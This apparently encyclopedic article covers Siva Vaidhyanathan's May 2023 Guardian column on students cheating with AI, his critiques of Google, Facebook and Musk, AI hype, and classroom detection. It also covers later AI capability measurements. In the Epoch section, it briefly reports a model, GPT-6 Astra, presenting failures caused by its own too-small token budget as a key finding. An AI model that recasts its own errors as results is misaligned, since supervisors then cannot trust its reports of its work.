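# Siva Vaidhyanathan's Guardian commentary on generative AI after ChatGPT

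## Vaidhyanathan's published record on generative AI

Siva Vaidhyanathan (born 1966) is an American media scholar and cultural historian who teaches at the University of Virginia and writes opinion columns for the Guardian. He is best known for books on copyright, Google and Facebook. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he has also written about generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. His confirmed work on the subject consists of one Guardian column, dated 18 May 2023, and a three-volume study of artificial intelligence that his university lists as in progress.

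### Career and books

His University of Virginia faculty page, *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, lists him as Robertson Professor of Media Studies and director of the Center for Media and Citizenship, which produces podcasts and a magazine. He spent five years as a journalist before entering academia, and received his doctorate in American Studies from the University of Texas at Austin in 1999. Before Virginia, he taught at New York University, Columbia and the University of Wisconsin at Madison, among other places. His listed courses include the introductory lecture in media studies and a graduate course on how to teach the subject, so students' use of chatbots is relevant to his teaching as well as his research.

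The short biography in VQR's *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, from the magazine that his center produces, names four main books. The faculty page adds an introductory volume and a collection that he edited with Carolyn Thomas. In order of publication they are:

- *Copyrights and Copywrongs* (2001), a history of American copyright law and a case against its steady expansion.
- *The Anarchist in the Library* (2004), on the struggle between free circulation and control of information in digital networks.
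- *Rewiring the Nation* (2007), the edited collection, on the place of technology in American studies.
- *The Googlization of Everything* (2011), on Google's power over what people find and come to know.
- *Intellectual Property: A Very Short Introduction* (2017), a primer on copyright, patents and trademarks.
- *Antisocial Media* (2018), on what Facebook does to public life and democracy.

Vaidhyanathan writes journalism as well as books. The University of Virginia calls him a regular columnist for the Guardian, and he also writes frequently for the technology magazine Wired, according to *Siva Vaidhyanathan*, a page from the university's Karsh Institute of Democracy. One of his Guardian columns from before ChatGPT, published on 8 October 2021, was about Facebook's troubles after the whistleblower Frances Haugen's disclosures.

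### What ChatGPT was

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with an account could type a request into a web page and get a reply in ordinary prose for free. The Cavalier Daily, the student newspaper at Vaidhyanathan's university, wrote in *Chatting about ChatGPT* (2023) that the program could provide written content in response to any text-based query. In *Accused*, a study of 49 Reddit posts by students whose teachers had accused them of cheating with ChatGPT, Gorichanaz (2023) more cautiously described its output as grammatical and "broadly correct" text on virtually any topic. The qualifier is needed because of how the program works.

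ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that its developer trains on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model deals in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the developer runs the text through the model, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. In mathematical terms, training pushes down the average of

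−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it on the basis of everything before. If the model put nearly all its probability on the right token, this quantity is close to zero. If it put nearly all of it on a wrong one, the quantity is large.

The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. After "The capital of Virginia is", it might give "Richmond" a probability of, say, 95 percent and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A thousand-word essay takes more than a thousand such steps. Because the draw is random, two students who enter the same assignment will usually get different essays, and ordinary plagiarism software may not match either one to an existing document.

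A model with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if writing an exam paper, instead of answering it. OpenAI therefore had people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, and used their judgments to train it towards replies that people preferred. *Collections* (2023), a blog by a university teacher who had already received ChatGPT assignments from students, mentioned in February of that year both the massive amount of writing and the substantial human input used in training.

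In neither stage does a person or program check each sentence of a new reply against the world. The replies were broadly correct because the training text contains a great deal of accurate writing, so much of what is probable is also true. But where that text was thin or contradictory, the early ChatGPT invented facts and references in the same even prose as everything else. When it came out, it could not search the web, and it did not show readers where its claims came from. UVA Today's *Faculty Members Weigh How To Enter the Brave New World of AI* reports that one concern among University of Virginia faculty was that developers scrape the internet for training data without consent or attention to copyright, the subject of Vaidhyanathan's first book.

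### What people meant by AI hype

AI hype means claims about what AI does or will soon do that go beyond the evidence available when people make them. Whether a claim is hype doesn't depend on whether it turns out to be true, so a prediction made in 2023 can be hype even if it later comes true.

A passage in Virginia Magazine, a publication about the university, shows how easily hype and evidence were mixed. It described ChatGPT and similar models as growing smarter and more "human" by the minute, if not the second. But a model's parameters stay fixed once the developer has finished a round of training, and the large gains came with new releases. The magazine then reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced system at the time, scored in the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 percent. This result is the more important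 half of the passage, and a reader who dismissed the whole passage as hype would have missed it. It is good evidence that the models improved steeply between two releases on one kind of test, but not that they were becoming more human.

Critics of AI hype often cite the field's history. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, part of a Communications of the ACM series on that history, found that disappointment was the main theme from the 1950s to the early 2000s, apart from a brief boom in expert systems in the 1980s. Programs that impressed people on toy problems in the laboratory failed when engineers tried to scale them up for practical use. This history is a fair reason to ask for evidence before believing a new claim, but it cannot settle what a system built on different methods, with far more data and computing power, can do.

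Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the term "artificial intelligence" itself. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a 1956 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender says it was a marketing term from the beginning, meant to cover a diverse set of problems, appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. The label now covers programs that calculate the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and generate text. Bender argues that grouping them together suggests a single technology can do all of these things. This argument is useful against the common mistake of treating success with proteins as evidence of what a chatbot can do. But an objection to the name doesn't settle whether a particular model can write a passable term paper, which people can find out by testing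 it.

Public debate about AI in 2023 tended toward extreme hope or extreme fear, and a professor writing about students and their essays that spring was joining it. *Readings and Videos for Classroom Use*, Long's annotated list for teachers, includes a talk by Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, who thought AI could bring the greatest positive transformation that education has ever seen. It also includes the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in AI development, and an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to destroy humanity and wanted to shut down its development altogether.

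### The Guardian columns

The list of Guardian columns in which Vaidhyanathan writes mainly about generative AI has one confirmed entry:

- "My students are using AI to cheat. Here's why it's a teachable moment", 18 May 2023.

Only one Guardian column by Vaidhyanathan on generative AI has been confirmed, and no columns on other subjects that mention it in passing. This count is probably incomplete. The university pages that call him a regular or frequent Guardian writer do not list his columns, and because he writes regularly on technology companies, he may well have returned to the subject. The one confirmed column is not enough to show a developing position.

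His work elsewhere adds little to this record. His author page at The Nation, an American magazine, lists one piece from after the release of ChatGPT, a feature of 11 December 2023 on how Elon Musk took over communications infrastructure. Its title and summary suggest an article about ownership and political power, and give no sign that generative AI is its subject. The announced subject of the three-volume study is the consequences of artificial intelligence, but the faculty page gives no titles or publication dates for the volumes.

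### The column of May 2023

The column appeared less than six months after ChatGPT did, at the end of the first spring semester in which American universities had to deal with it. A University of Virginia (2023) report on generative AI in teaching and learning describes that semester as the time when its faculty and students first grappled with the technology's possible effects on learning and assessment. By mid-semester, 42 percent of the 504 students who answered the university's survey had used AI for coursework "in some fashion". That phrase can cover anything from asking for an explanation of a hard concept to handing in a generated essay, so the figure is not a rate of cheating. Still, a Virginia professor who found AI in student work that spring had not come across a rare case.

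The university was developing its own position at the same time. Kelly (2023), in *Coping With Artificial Intelligence Will Take Some Real Work*, reported that a seven-member task force, which included an Honor Committee representative, had brought more than 300 faculty members together for discussions and collected survey responses. Its report is dated June 2023. In Kelly's summary of its advice, students should be taught to harness generative AI but should not use ChatGPT to write their papers. Vaidhyanathan published his column before the task force published its conclusions, so the dates do not suggest that he was responding to them.

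No independent account of the column's reasoning has turned up, so the title is the only guide to what he argued, and newspaper editors usually write the titles. Taken at face value, it means that his students were using AI to cheat and that the right response includes teaching them something. That differs from simply demanding bans or punishment, though it does not exclude either. No independent source describes the lesson. It might have concerned how the software works, why anyone writes essays, or honesty, each of which could support a quite different argument. There is also no independent report of how many students were involved, what he counted as cheating, how he detected it or what he did next. The claim about his students is a case report, one observer's account of one setting without a comparison group.

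Some of Vaidhyanathan's colleagues discussed generative AI with the university's press, but their remarks can't fill the gap in his published record because they aren't evidence of his own position, though he may have agreed with them. One colleague, Pennock, told UVA Today that generative AI "is not something that we can just wish away" and that it could have benefits for teaching. In Virginia Magazine, Pennock raised a worry about the university's basic purpose, asking whether teachers could still differentiate people who are learning from people who are not.

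### Reception

There is no known published reply to the column, letter to the editor about it, or scholarly work citing it, and no known syllabus or teaching guide assigns it. It is therefore impossible to say which of its claims readers accepted or disputed.

The only evidence on the use of Vaidhyanathan's column in teaching is its absence from Long's list of 21 readings and two videos, most of them from 2023, all chosen as possible material for classes on generative AI. The list includes the education researcher Chris Dede on academic integrity and Kartik Chandra's message to the graduating class of 2023 about the worth of their own words, both close in subject to a column on cheating. One teacher's selection is weak evidence, since Long may never have seen the column or may have preferred other pieces, and much classroom use leaves no public record.

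## His earlier criticism of Google and Facebook, applied to AI companies

Vaidhyanathan's books on Google and Facebook are about private companies taking over the ways people find information and talk to each other. They are the best available guide to what he might think of AI companies, but he is not known to have published that comparison. His only known direct remark on an AI company is in *Elon Musk's Real Threat to Democracy Isn't What You Think* (2023), a feature for The Nation. He calls Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and xAI, which builds chatbots, "moonshot vanity projects" that may never find a market. He was judging two of Musk's businesses, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on generative AI in general. Any conclusion drawn from his books about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's chatbots is therefore an inference, and its reliability depends on how closely these companies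 resemble the ones he studied.

### Google

When Vaidhyanathan's *The Googlization of Everything* appeared in 2011, Google's search engine was free and already dominant. In his account of the business, as summarised by the Canadian magazine Maclean's, advertisers paid Google billions to use what it collected about its users, so the users were the product and the advertisers were the customers. Google therefore had a reason to record as much as it could of what people searched for and clicked on.

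Vaidhyanathan argued that people depended on Google partly because it worked well and partly because of what governments had left undone. The early web was disorderly, and no public body offered a reliable way to find things on it. He calls this "public failure", by analogy with market failure. It occurs when a state can't deliver a service that people need, sometimes because politicians have cut the responsible agency while the public still expects a lot from it. For example, de Rivera (2013) explained in a review for the International Journal of Communication that no public enterprise could scan the millions of volumes in public libraries, so universities accepted Google's help and saw the company as a benefactor.

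He traced the harm to choices in Google's design. Its ranking relied on links, which favoured popular and established sites over accurate or new ones. Personalised results were useful for shopping but bad for learning about the world, because two people who asked the same question could get different pictures of it. Users could opt out of much of the tracking, but most did not know enough to do so. "Defaults matter all the time," he wrote. According to De Rivera, he called the power a company gains by choosing those defaults "infrastructural imperialism". He proposed regulating search and creating a public Human Knowledge Project, modelled on the Human Genome Project, to organise the world's information.

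Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2011), written from a free-market position, objected that no planner could know which sources of knowledge would still work in a hundred years. The reviewer argued that markets discover this by experiment, and that a public project would have started from Encyclopedia Britannica and never arrived at Wikipedia. ChatGPT gives this objection some support, since a much smaller company that no government had planned seriously challenged Google search. *Review of The Googlization of Everything* (2011) argued that Vaidhyanathan showed that people used Google widely, but not how far it was their "primary lens" on the world, so Google's power to set agendas was less certain than he implied.

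The argument about search applies most directly to Google, which is now one of the main AI companies. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* covered the company's replacement of its traditional search box with one built around AI, a change the presenter, Meghna Chakrabarti, described as "killing the link". Readers given a page of links, however biased its order, still chose a source and could judge it for themselves, but a generated answer makes much of that choice for them. The likely error also changes, from a link-based ranking that can put a popular page above an accurate one to a chatbot that can produce a probable but false sentence.

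### Facebook

Facebook also made its money from advertising, but in *Antisocial Media* Vaidhyanathan was more concerned with how it held people's attention. Kalpokas (2018), in *Book Review*, described the mechanism. Facebook gives small rewards, such as likes on a photo, at unpredictable moments, and people keep coming back in the hope of another, as gamblers do in a casino. The company records what they and their friends do, uses this record to select posts that each person will probably like, and sells advertisers access to groups as small as several dozen people. Posts that stir strong approval or anger get the most response, so they spread furthest, whether or not they are true. Facebook also tracks people without accounts, keeping "shadow profiles" of them, as Front Porch Republic noted in its discussion of the book.

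Vaidhyanathan blamed the harm on Facebook's business model, so he had little hope that better content moderation or clearer labels on political advertisements would fix it. "The problem with Facebook is Facebook," he wrote. According to Gorwa's *The Last of the Unicorns* (2019), he wanted a comprehensive privacy law and wanted Instagram and WhatsApp split from Facebook, but didn't expect either soon in the United States. He also thought a boycott would be futile, because people stayed on Facebook when everyone else was there.

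Gorwa thought the book was too quick to blame one company for problems with many causes, including decades of permissive American policy. He also complained that it treated open research questions as settled, such as whether "filter bubbles" (feeds that show people only what they already agree with) have much effect once researchers account for what people read and hear elsewhere. If the evidence that Facebook damaged democracy is weaker than Vaidhyanathan suggested, a warning that AI will repeat the damage is weaker too.

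The incentives behind a paid chatbot also differ from Facebook's. Facebook sold more advertisements when people spent more time on it. A chatbot subscriber on a flat monthly fee brings in the same money whether they use the program all day or once a week, but heavy use costs the company far more in computing. Unpredictable rewards kept people looking at Facebook, but a chatbot mostly becomes less useful when its answers are unpredictable. The company still wants subscribers to renew, so it has a reason to please them even when they are wrong. If a company sells advertising around its chatbot's replies, its incentives are much closer to Facebook's.

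A different part of the book fits AI better. Kalpokas reports that Vaidhyanathan saw the large technology companies as competing to run all of people's daily lives, with the winner meeting every need and holding all the data. An AI assistant that reads someone's email, books their travel and drafts their reports would come closer to this than a social network did.

### Techno-fundamentalism

Vaidhyanathan calls the faith he found behind both companies techno-fundamentalism. *What is Techno-Fundamentalism?*, an extract from a paper on civil society, quotes his 2006 definition, which includes the sense that "invention is the best of all possible methods of confronting problems". De Rivera's account of the 2011 book adds that the believer turns to technology even for problems that technology created. A school that responds to chatbot cheating by buying detection software, without asking what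 its essays are for, would be a fair example, though not one of his. The term describes how someone chooses solutions, and a person who reasons this way may still be right about what a given machine can do.

He explained Facebook more by this faith than by greed. Inside Higher Ed quotes him as writing that Silicon Valley's leaders believed "too firmly in their own omnipotence and benevolence". He thought that if Mark Zuckerberg had been more interested in plain growth, he might have hesitated to build something so hard to govern. Kalpokas thought Vaidhyanathan accepted Zuckerberg's professed good intentions too easily.

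AI executives have talked about danger much more openly. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became so hyped, quotes a February 2023 statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the transition to superintelligence "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". Someone with a simple faith in technology would probably not call the project "scary". But the statement also makes OpenAI's work sound more important than almost anything else people have done, which is useful to a company that is raising money, whether or not Altman intended it.

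### Musk and the ownership of infrastructure

In the Nation feature, Vaidhyanathan shifts his focus from websites to infrastructure. He divides media into three layers: infrastructure (cables, satellites and routers), applications (such as Google and Facebook, which sort what people see) and content. He argues that people can usually choose their applications but rarely have a meaningful choice of infrastructure, so whoever controls infrastructure has the most power. His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX, which by then had launched more than 5,000 satellites and served more than 60 countries. During the war in Ukraine, Musk refused to extend Starlink's service into territory that Russia occupied. Vaidhyanathan considers it dangerous that one unaccountable owner could make such a decision.

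He thought private ownership made the danger worse. Shareholders, regulators and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) can all put pressure on a publicly traded company. SpaceX was privately held and faced less of this pressure. He also criticised venture capitalists for giving large sums to unproven founders on instinct. As examples of where this leads, he cited the blood-testing company Theranos and Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business FTX, both of which collapsed and ended in criminal cases. He wanted a serious study of the costs and benefits of nationalising Starlink.

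The three layers fit generative AI well. Chips and data centres are the infrastructure, chatbots are the applications, and the text and images they produce are the content. A student can switch chatbots in a minute because a chatbot, unlike Facebook, is just as useful when the student's friends use a different one. But few companies can afford to build the largest data centres, so there may be very little competition in infrastructure, even if lively competition among chatbots makes that hard to see. His criticism of venture capital applies less well, because the public could test ChatGPT from the start, whereas Theranos kept outsiders from examining its machines.

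### Copyright and training data

Vaidhyanathan's *Copyrights and Copywrongs* argues against the expansion of copyright. VQR gives the book's subtitle as *The Rise of Intellectual Property and How It Threatens Creativity*. Writers and artists who want AI companies to license their work before training on it are asking for more control over copying, so the book offers them less support than his attacks on Google might suggest.

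Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI directly. Developers cannot feasibly find every rights holder, let alone strike a deal with each, and most new competitors could not afford to license so much material at current prices. A licensing rule would therefore protect the largest AI companies from competition, and Techdirt doubts it would protect artists' incomes.

American courts have so far taken a middle course. Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* describes two cases in which judges mostly sided with the developers because they considered training a transformative use of the books. In the case against Anthropic, however, Judge William Alsup held that this defence did not cover pirated copies, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, an amount that would bankrupt most start-ups.

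Vaidhyanathan objected to Google's book-scanning project partly because of who was making the rules. According to *Review of The Googlization of Everything*, he saw the project as an attempt to change copyright policy through a class-action lawsuit instead of the normal process of public decision-making. The same objection applies to AI training as long as judges and company lawyers settle its terms case by case.

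### The money behind AI enthusiasm

Investors gain when other people believe in a young company's future, often long before the company earns a profit. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) therefore calls hype a structural part of an industry that runs on venture capital. Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* reports that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of their investment that quarter. This gave founders in other fields a good reason to describe their products as AI. Bankman-Fried, one of Vaidhyanathan's cautionary examples, had earlier led a $580 million investment round for Anthropic.

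Established companies have also spent heavily. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put global corporate investment in AI at $581.69 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. The index put organisational adoption at 88 percent. The investment figure reflects what companies expect from AI, which may differ from what they will earn. The adoption figure is better evidence that organisations find some use for AI, although an organisation that has adopted it may use it very little.

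Companies with an interest in AI do not always exaggerate. Harvard's Ash Center noted that Amazon and Google tried to lower business customers' expectations of generative AI because it was expensive, made mistakes and had uncertain value. The center added that they did this in ways that preserved the wider excitement, which was good for their cloud computing businesses.

Unlike Google and Facebook as Vaidhyanathan's books describe them, AI developers charge many of their users directly. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and bill businesses by the token. A customer who pays every month and can cancel has a reason to notice whether the product works, so continued payment is better evidence of its value than heavy use of a free website. This evidence isn't conclusive, because managers also buy software out of fear of falling behind their competitors.

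Computing costs are another difference. Once Google had built its index, answering one more search cost very little. Each chatbot reply takes much more computing, so an AI company can gain customers quickly and still lose money. That is a reason to doubt that AI companies will become as profitable as Google. But high costs also keep most competitors out, which supports Vaidhyanathan's concern about concentrated power. A company that depends on investors to pay its computing bills also has to keep them confident, so it has more reason to make optimistic predictions than Google had in 2011, when advertising already paid for its growth.

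### What a financial motive proves

A company's interest in a claim makes its word less informative, but it does not make the claim false. Probability theory shows why. Suppose a company announces that its model can do a certain task. The announcement should change a listener's odds that the claim is true as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(announcement if true) / P(announcement if false).

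If the company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the announcement raises the odds that the claim is true ninefold. A strong financial interest might raise the second probability to 0.6, and then the odds rise by only half. If the company is equally likely to make the announcement in either case, the listener learns nothing from the announcement. The motive would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to make the announcement when the claim was false than when it was true, and profit alone doesn't have that effect. The listener needs an independent test, whose result depends much less on what the company wants.

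Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, had a strong financial reason to exaggerate, but the company's claims were discredited by evidence that its blood tests were inaccurate. Bankman-Fried's crimes were a good reason to look closely at the companies he had backed, but they aren't evidence about whether Anthropic's models can write working code. The same reasoning applies to Vaidhyanathan. Technology Liberation Front suggested that he used alarm to sell books, but even if he did, he could still be right about Google's default settings.

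## What classroom reports and later measurements show

Vaidhyanathan's May 2023 column described one teacher's experience in its title, and many other teachers have since published similar accounts. These reports are good evidence of how students use chatbots, but not of how many do. Researchers have measured the abilities of AI models much more carefully, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than the one his students had.

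### Reports from classrooms

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, students began asking the librarian Leo Lo for books and articles that the chatbot had invented. Lo, who then worked at another institution and is now the University of Virginia's librarian, tells the story in UVA Today's *Q&A*. The students had not necessarily cheated, but they had trusted a source they did not know how to check.

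At Virginia, the public policy professor Andrew Pennock showed colleagues in April 2023 how a student might use ChatGPT. In about five minutes it came up with an idea for a policy paper, outlined it, and wrote and edited a short portion. Pennock thought the ideas fell short of what he expected from students but were a good start. According to UVA Magazine's *No ifs, ands or bots?* (2023), 27 percent of the faculty and 23 percent of the students who answered the university's survey believed that students who used AI were keeping to the honor code. Students also said 23 percent of their classes had a clear statement on AI, so in most classes it was hard to know what counted as cheating.

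In *The teacher's paradox* (2025), Keefe Reuther, a biologist at the University of California, San Diego, reports that about one in five first-year students handed in AI-generated code for a coding and data analysis assignment without ever running it. He describes code that looked elegant but crashed at once. In Britain, Mark Shanahan of the University of Surrey reported in Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?* (2025) that his department had pulled about 40 of roughly 900 pieces of work for misconduct, most of them for obvious AI use. At the end of that year, he judged that more than half of his foundation students, who enter with lower grades, had used AI for sources, case studies or the writing itself.

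In the spring of 2026, the literary scholar Jonathan Bate required his students at Arizona State University to end each main assignment with one of five statements about their use of AI, ranging from none to work done entirely by AI. He told them that he would be very happy with the first and furious with the last. Bate (2026), in *What my students taught me about AI*, calls the results very encouraging and the statements honest in almost all cases. However, he gives no counts, and a student who had let a chatbot write the essay had an obvious reason to choose a different statement. His account is better evidence that some students dislike AI. One wrote that they were an artist and would rather hand in their own terrible writing.

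### Why detected cases undercount use

Suppose that 20 of 100 students use AI on an essay and graders catch a quarter of them. The teacher sees five cases. In general,

cases caught = students × share who use AI × share of users caught.

The teacher knows the first number and the result, but not the two shares. Five cases could mean that five students used AI and all were caught, or that 50 did and nine in ten went undetected. Reuther's one in five is close to a minimum for that assignment, because the crashing code exposed only students who had not run it. Reuther suspected that many more had gone unnoticed. If half of the AI users went undetected, the true share was 40 percent.

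Graders also suspect honest students. If they wrongly suspect 5 percent of the 80 honest students in the example, they add four students to the five real cases, and nearly half of the suspects are innocent. People are not very good at telling AI writing from human writing by eye. In a linguistics class at Virginia in 2023, students were asked whether a person or an AI had written each of several passages. AI had written all of them, but some students guessed wrong. About three years before his article, Bate noticed that his first-year students' grammar was improving and concluded that they had started taking his advice to run a spell check.

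Detection software has the same difficulty in a more technical form. Oravec (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Implications for Academic Cheating*, describes programs such as GPTZero, which measure a text's perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts its words. Perplexity comes from the same quantity that training pushes down:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A text has a perplexity close to 1 if the model gave each word a probability close to 1. Chatbots tend to use probable words, so their prose usually scores low, and the software treats a low score as a sign of AI. But a student who writes plain, conventional sentences may also score low, and a chatbot's draft may score high after a student rewrites it. Oravec notes that the scores can't settle a case. Alan Greene, a law lecturer at Birmingham, calls such clues "sniff tests" and quotes a colleague who complained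 that "AI is everywhere…but we have no evidence to prove it."

The share of users that teachers catch also changes over time. Teachers caught many early users through invented references, but Greene says students have learned to remove them. A university that recorded fewer cases in 2026 than in 2023 might have more honest students, or just students with better software.

### Students, assignments or the technology

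Teachers who agree about what happened disagree about who is to blame. The Nation's *Don't Blame Students for Using ChatGPT to Cheat*, written as professors revised their syllabuses for the first semester with ChatGPT, blames the universities. It argues that students already paid essay mills to write their papers, and that ChatGPT only automated this. If colleges sell a degree as a route to a job, and students work long hours to afford it, cutting corners is a reasonable response. The article does not excuse cheating, but it predicts that detection software will make plagiarism worse by destroying trust.

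This explains why students were willing to cheat before 2022, but it explains less about how many did, which probably depended partly on price. An essay mill charges money and takes time, while ChatGPT was free and took minutes. Shanahan wrote that 2025 was the first year of his 15 in academia when most essays in some areas clearly involved generative AI. Reuther's homework was meant as a safe place to practise, so lack of time or interest explains the cheating there better than fear of a bad grade does.

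Unclear rules may be partly to blame. Gabrielle Bray, a former chair of Virginia's Honor Committee, thought that some students used AI unethically in the spring of 2023, but she found this understandable because nobody had told them what was allowed. Oravec would call much of this cheating "misattributed co-authorship", in which the offence is hiding the collaborator. Bate's five statements applied that idea by letting students admit to some help without being punished.

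Others want to change the assignments. Greene, who hated exams as a student, sees no solution except bringing them back, though he admits that many universities lack the rooms and that students may avoid the first universities to try it. Joseph Moxley, an English professor at the University of South Florida, wants more writing instead, with teachers checking chat logs and asking students to explain their decisions. Pennock suggested raising the standard so that a bare-bones essay no longer earns a C. He had told UVA Today that it was "a losing battle to be adversarial with students" about AI. Lo teaches AI literacy but told a professor elsewhere that it was defensible to ban AI from a course if using it would keep students from developing a skill they had to learn.

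These proposals are easier to argue for than to test. Reuther moved the main assessments into supervised exams and let a higher grade on the final replace the midterm grade. Students used AI only for practice, with custom chatbots that ask questions instead of giving answers. In the first quarter, the median score was 15 percent higher on the final than on the midterm. That is encouraging, but students usually know more by the end of a course, and the two exams may have differed in difficulty. Measuring how much the new design helped would require a comparison with similar students taught the old way.

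### How far the models have advanced

Reports from 2023 describe software that is now very old. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR has people do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to how their success falls as the tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is

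P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If h were four hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is about 400 times as long, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. The paper found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

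ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours is 180 times GPT-4's horizon.

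The rise also surprised people who study it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 27 hours measured in November was not far above the forecast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, though, the horizon could rise again before the year ends.

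The change is even plainer in mathematics. In 2023, ChatGPT often failed at school arithmetic. In the autumn of 2026, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. Anyone who formed an opinion of AI from the essays of spring 2023 and has not tried it since is badly out of date.

### Real work and reliability

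A time horizon is usually measured at a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for most jobs. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in early 2026, had a time horizon of more than 12 hours at 50 percent success but about one hour at 80 percent. Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models very effectively on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. It is harder to train a model to choose a promising research question.

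METR tested models on some tasks of the second kind. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of task too. METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

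Data from inside the AI companies show a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with projections based on METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong objection to using the chart to forecast AI's performance in an office. AI still progressed on the tasks METR measured, and OpenAI's agents improved on real work as well. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

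The research group Epoch AI tested models on its employees' tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements in the first round. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor would worry more about that claim than about the small budget, which is a mistake a junior researcher might make.

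*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the second round, in November, met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless averaged 82 percent, 17 points more than the leaders a few weeks earlier. Before publishing the first results, Epoch had also dropped a basic charting task because a model could already do it well enough, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes them look somewhat less useful than they are.

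*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models for failures on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors of this size add up in long jobs. If a program gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time.

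Mistakes in reading images made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers had also kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a model fails on an ordinary simple question. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that the remaining weaknesses of the best models were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. This is a large change from the earlier chatbot, which made up books that students then went to Lo's library to find.

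### What the sceptics got right

Vaidhyanathan is not known to have commented on any of these results, but other critics of AI hype have made claims that can be checked against them. Bender argues that researchers have long passed off large datasets and varied benchmarks as proof of general ability. That was a fair criticism of tests that covered a few kinds of language puzzle, but it is less convincing now that a single model can write software, analyse data and plan research, even if it does some of these things badly. Still, none of the tests described here shows that a model can learn as flexibly as a person, the kind of generality Bender doubts most.

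Gebru and Bender (2026) dismissed AI companies' recent claims about hacking and mathematics as hype in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay published that summer in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argued that the mathematical results were less new than they looked, but the proofs of that autumn have made this argument outdated. Their argument about hacking has held up better. They blamed the incidents on poor security and objected to calling models "rogue", because it shifts responsibility from a company to its product. A company is responsible for securing its systems however capable its models are, and this duty becomes more important as the models become more capable.

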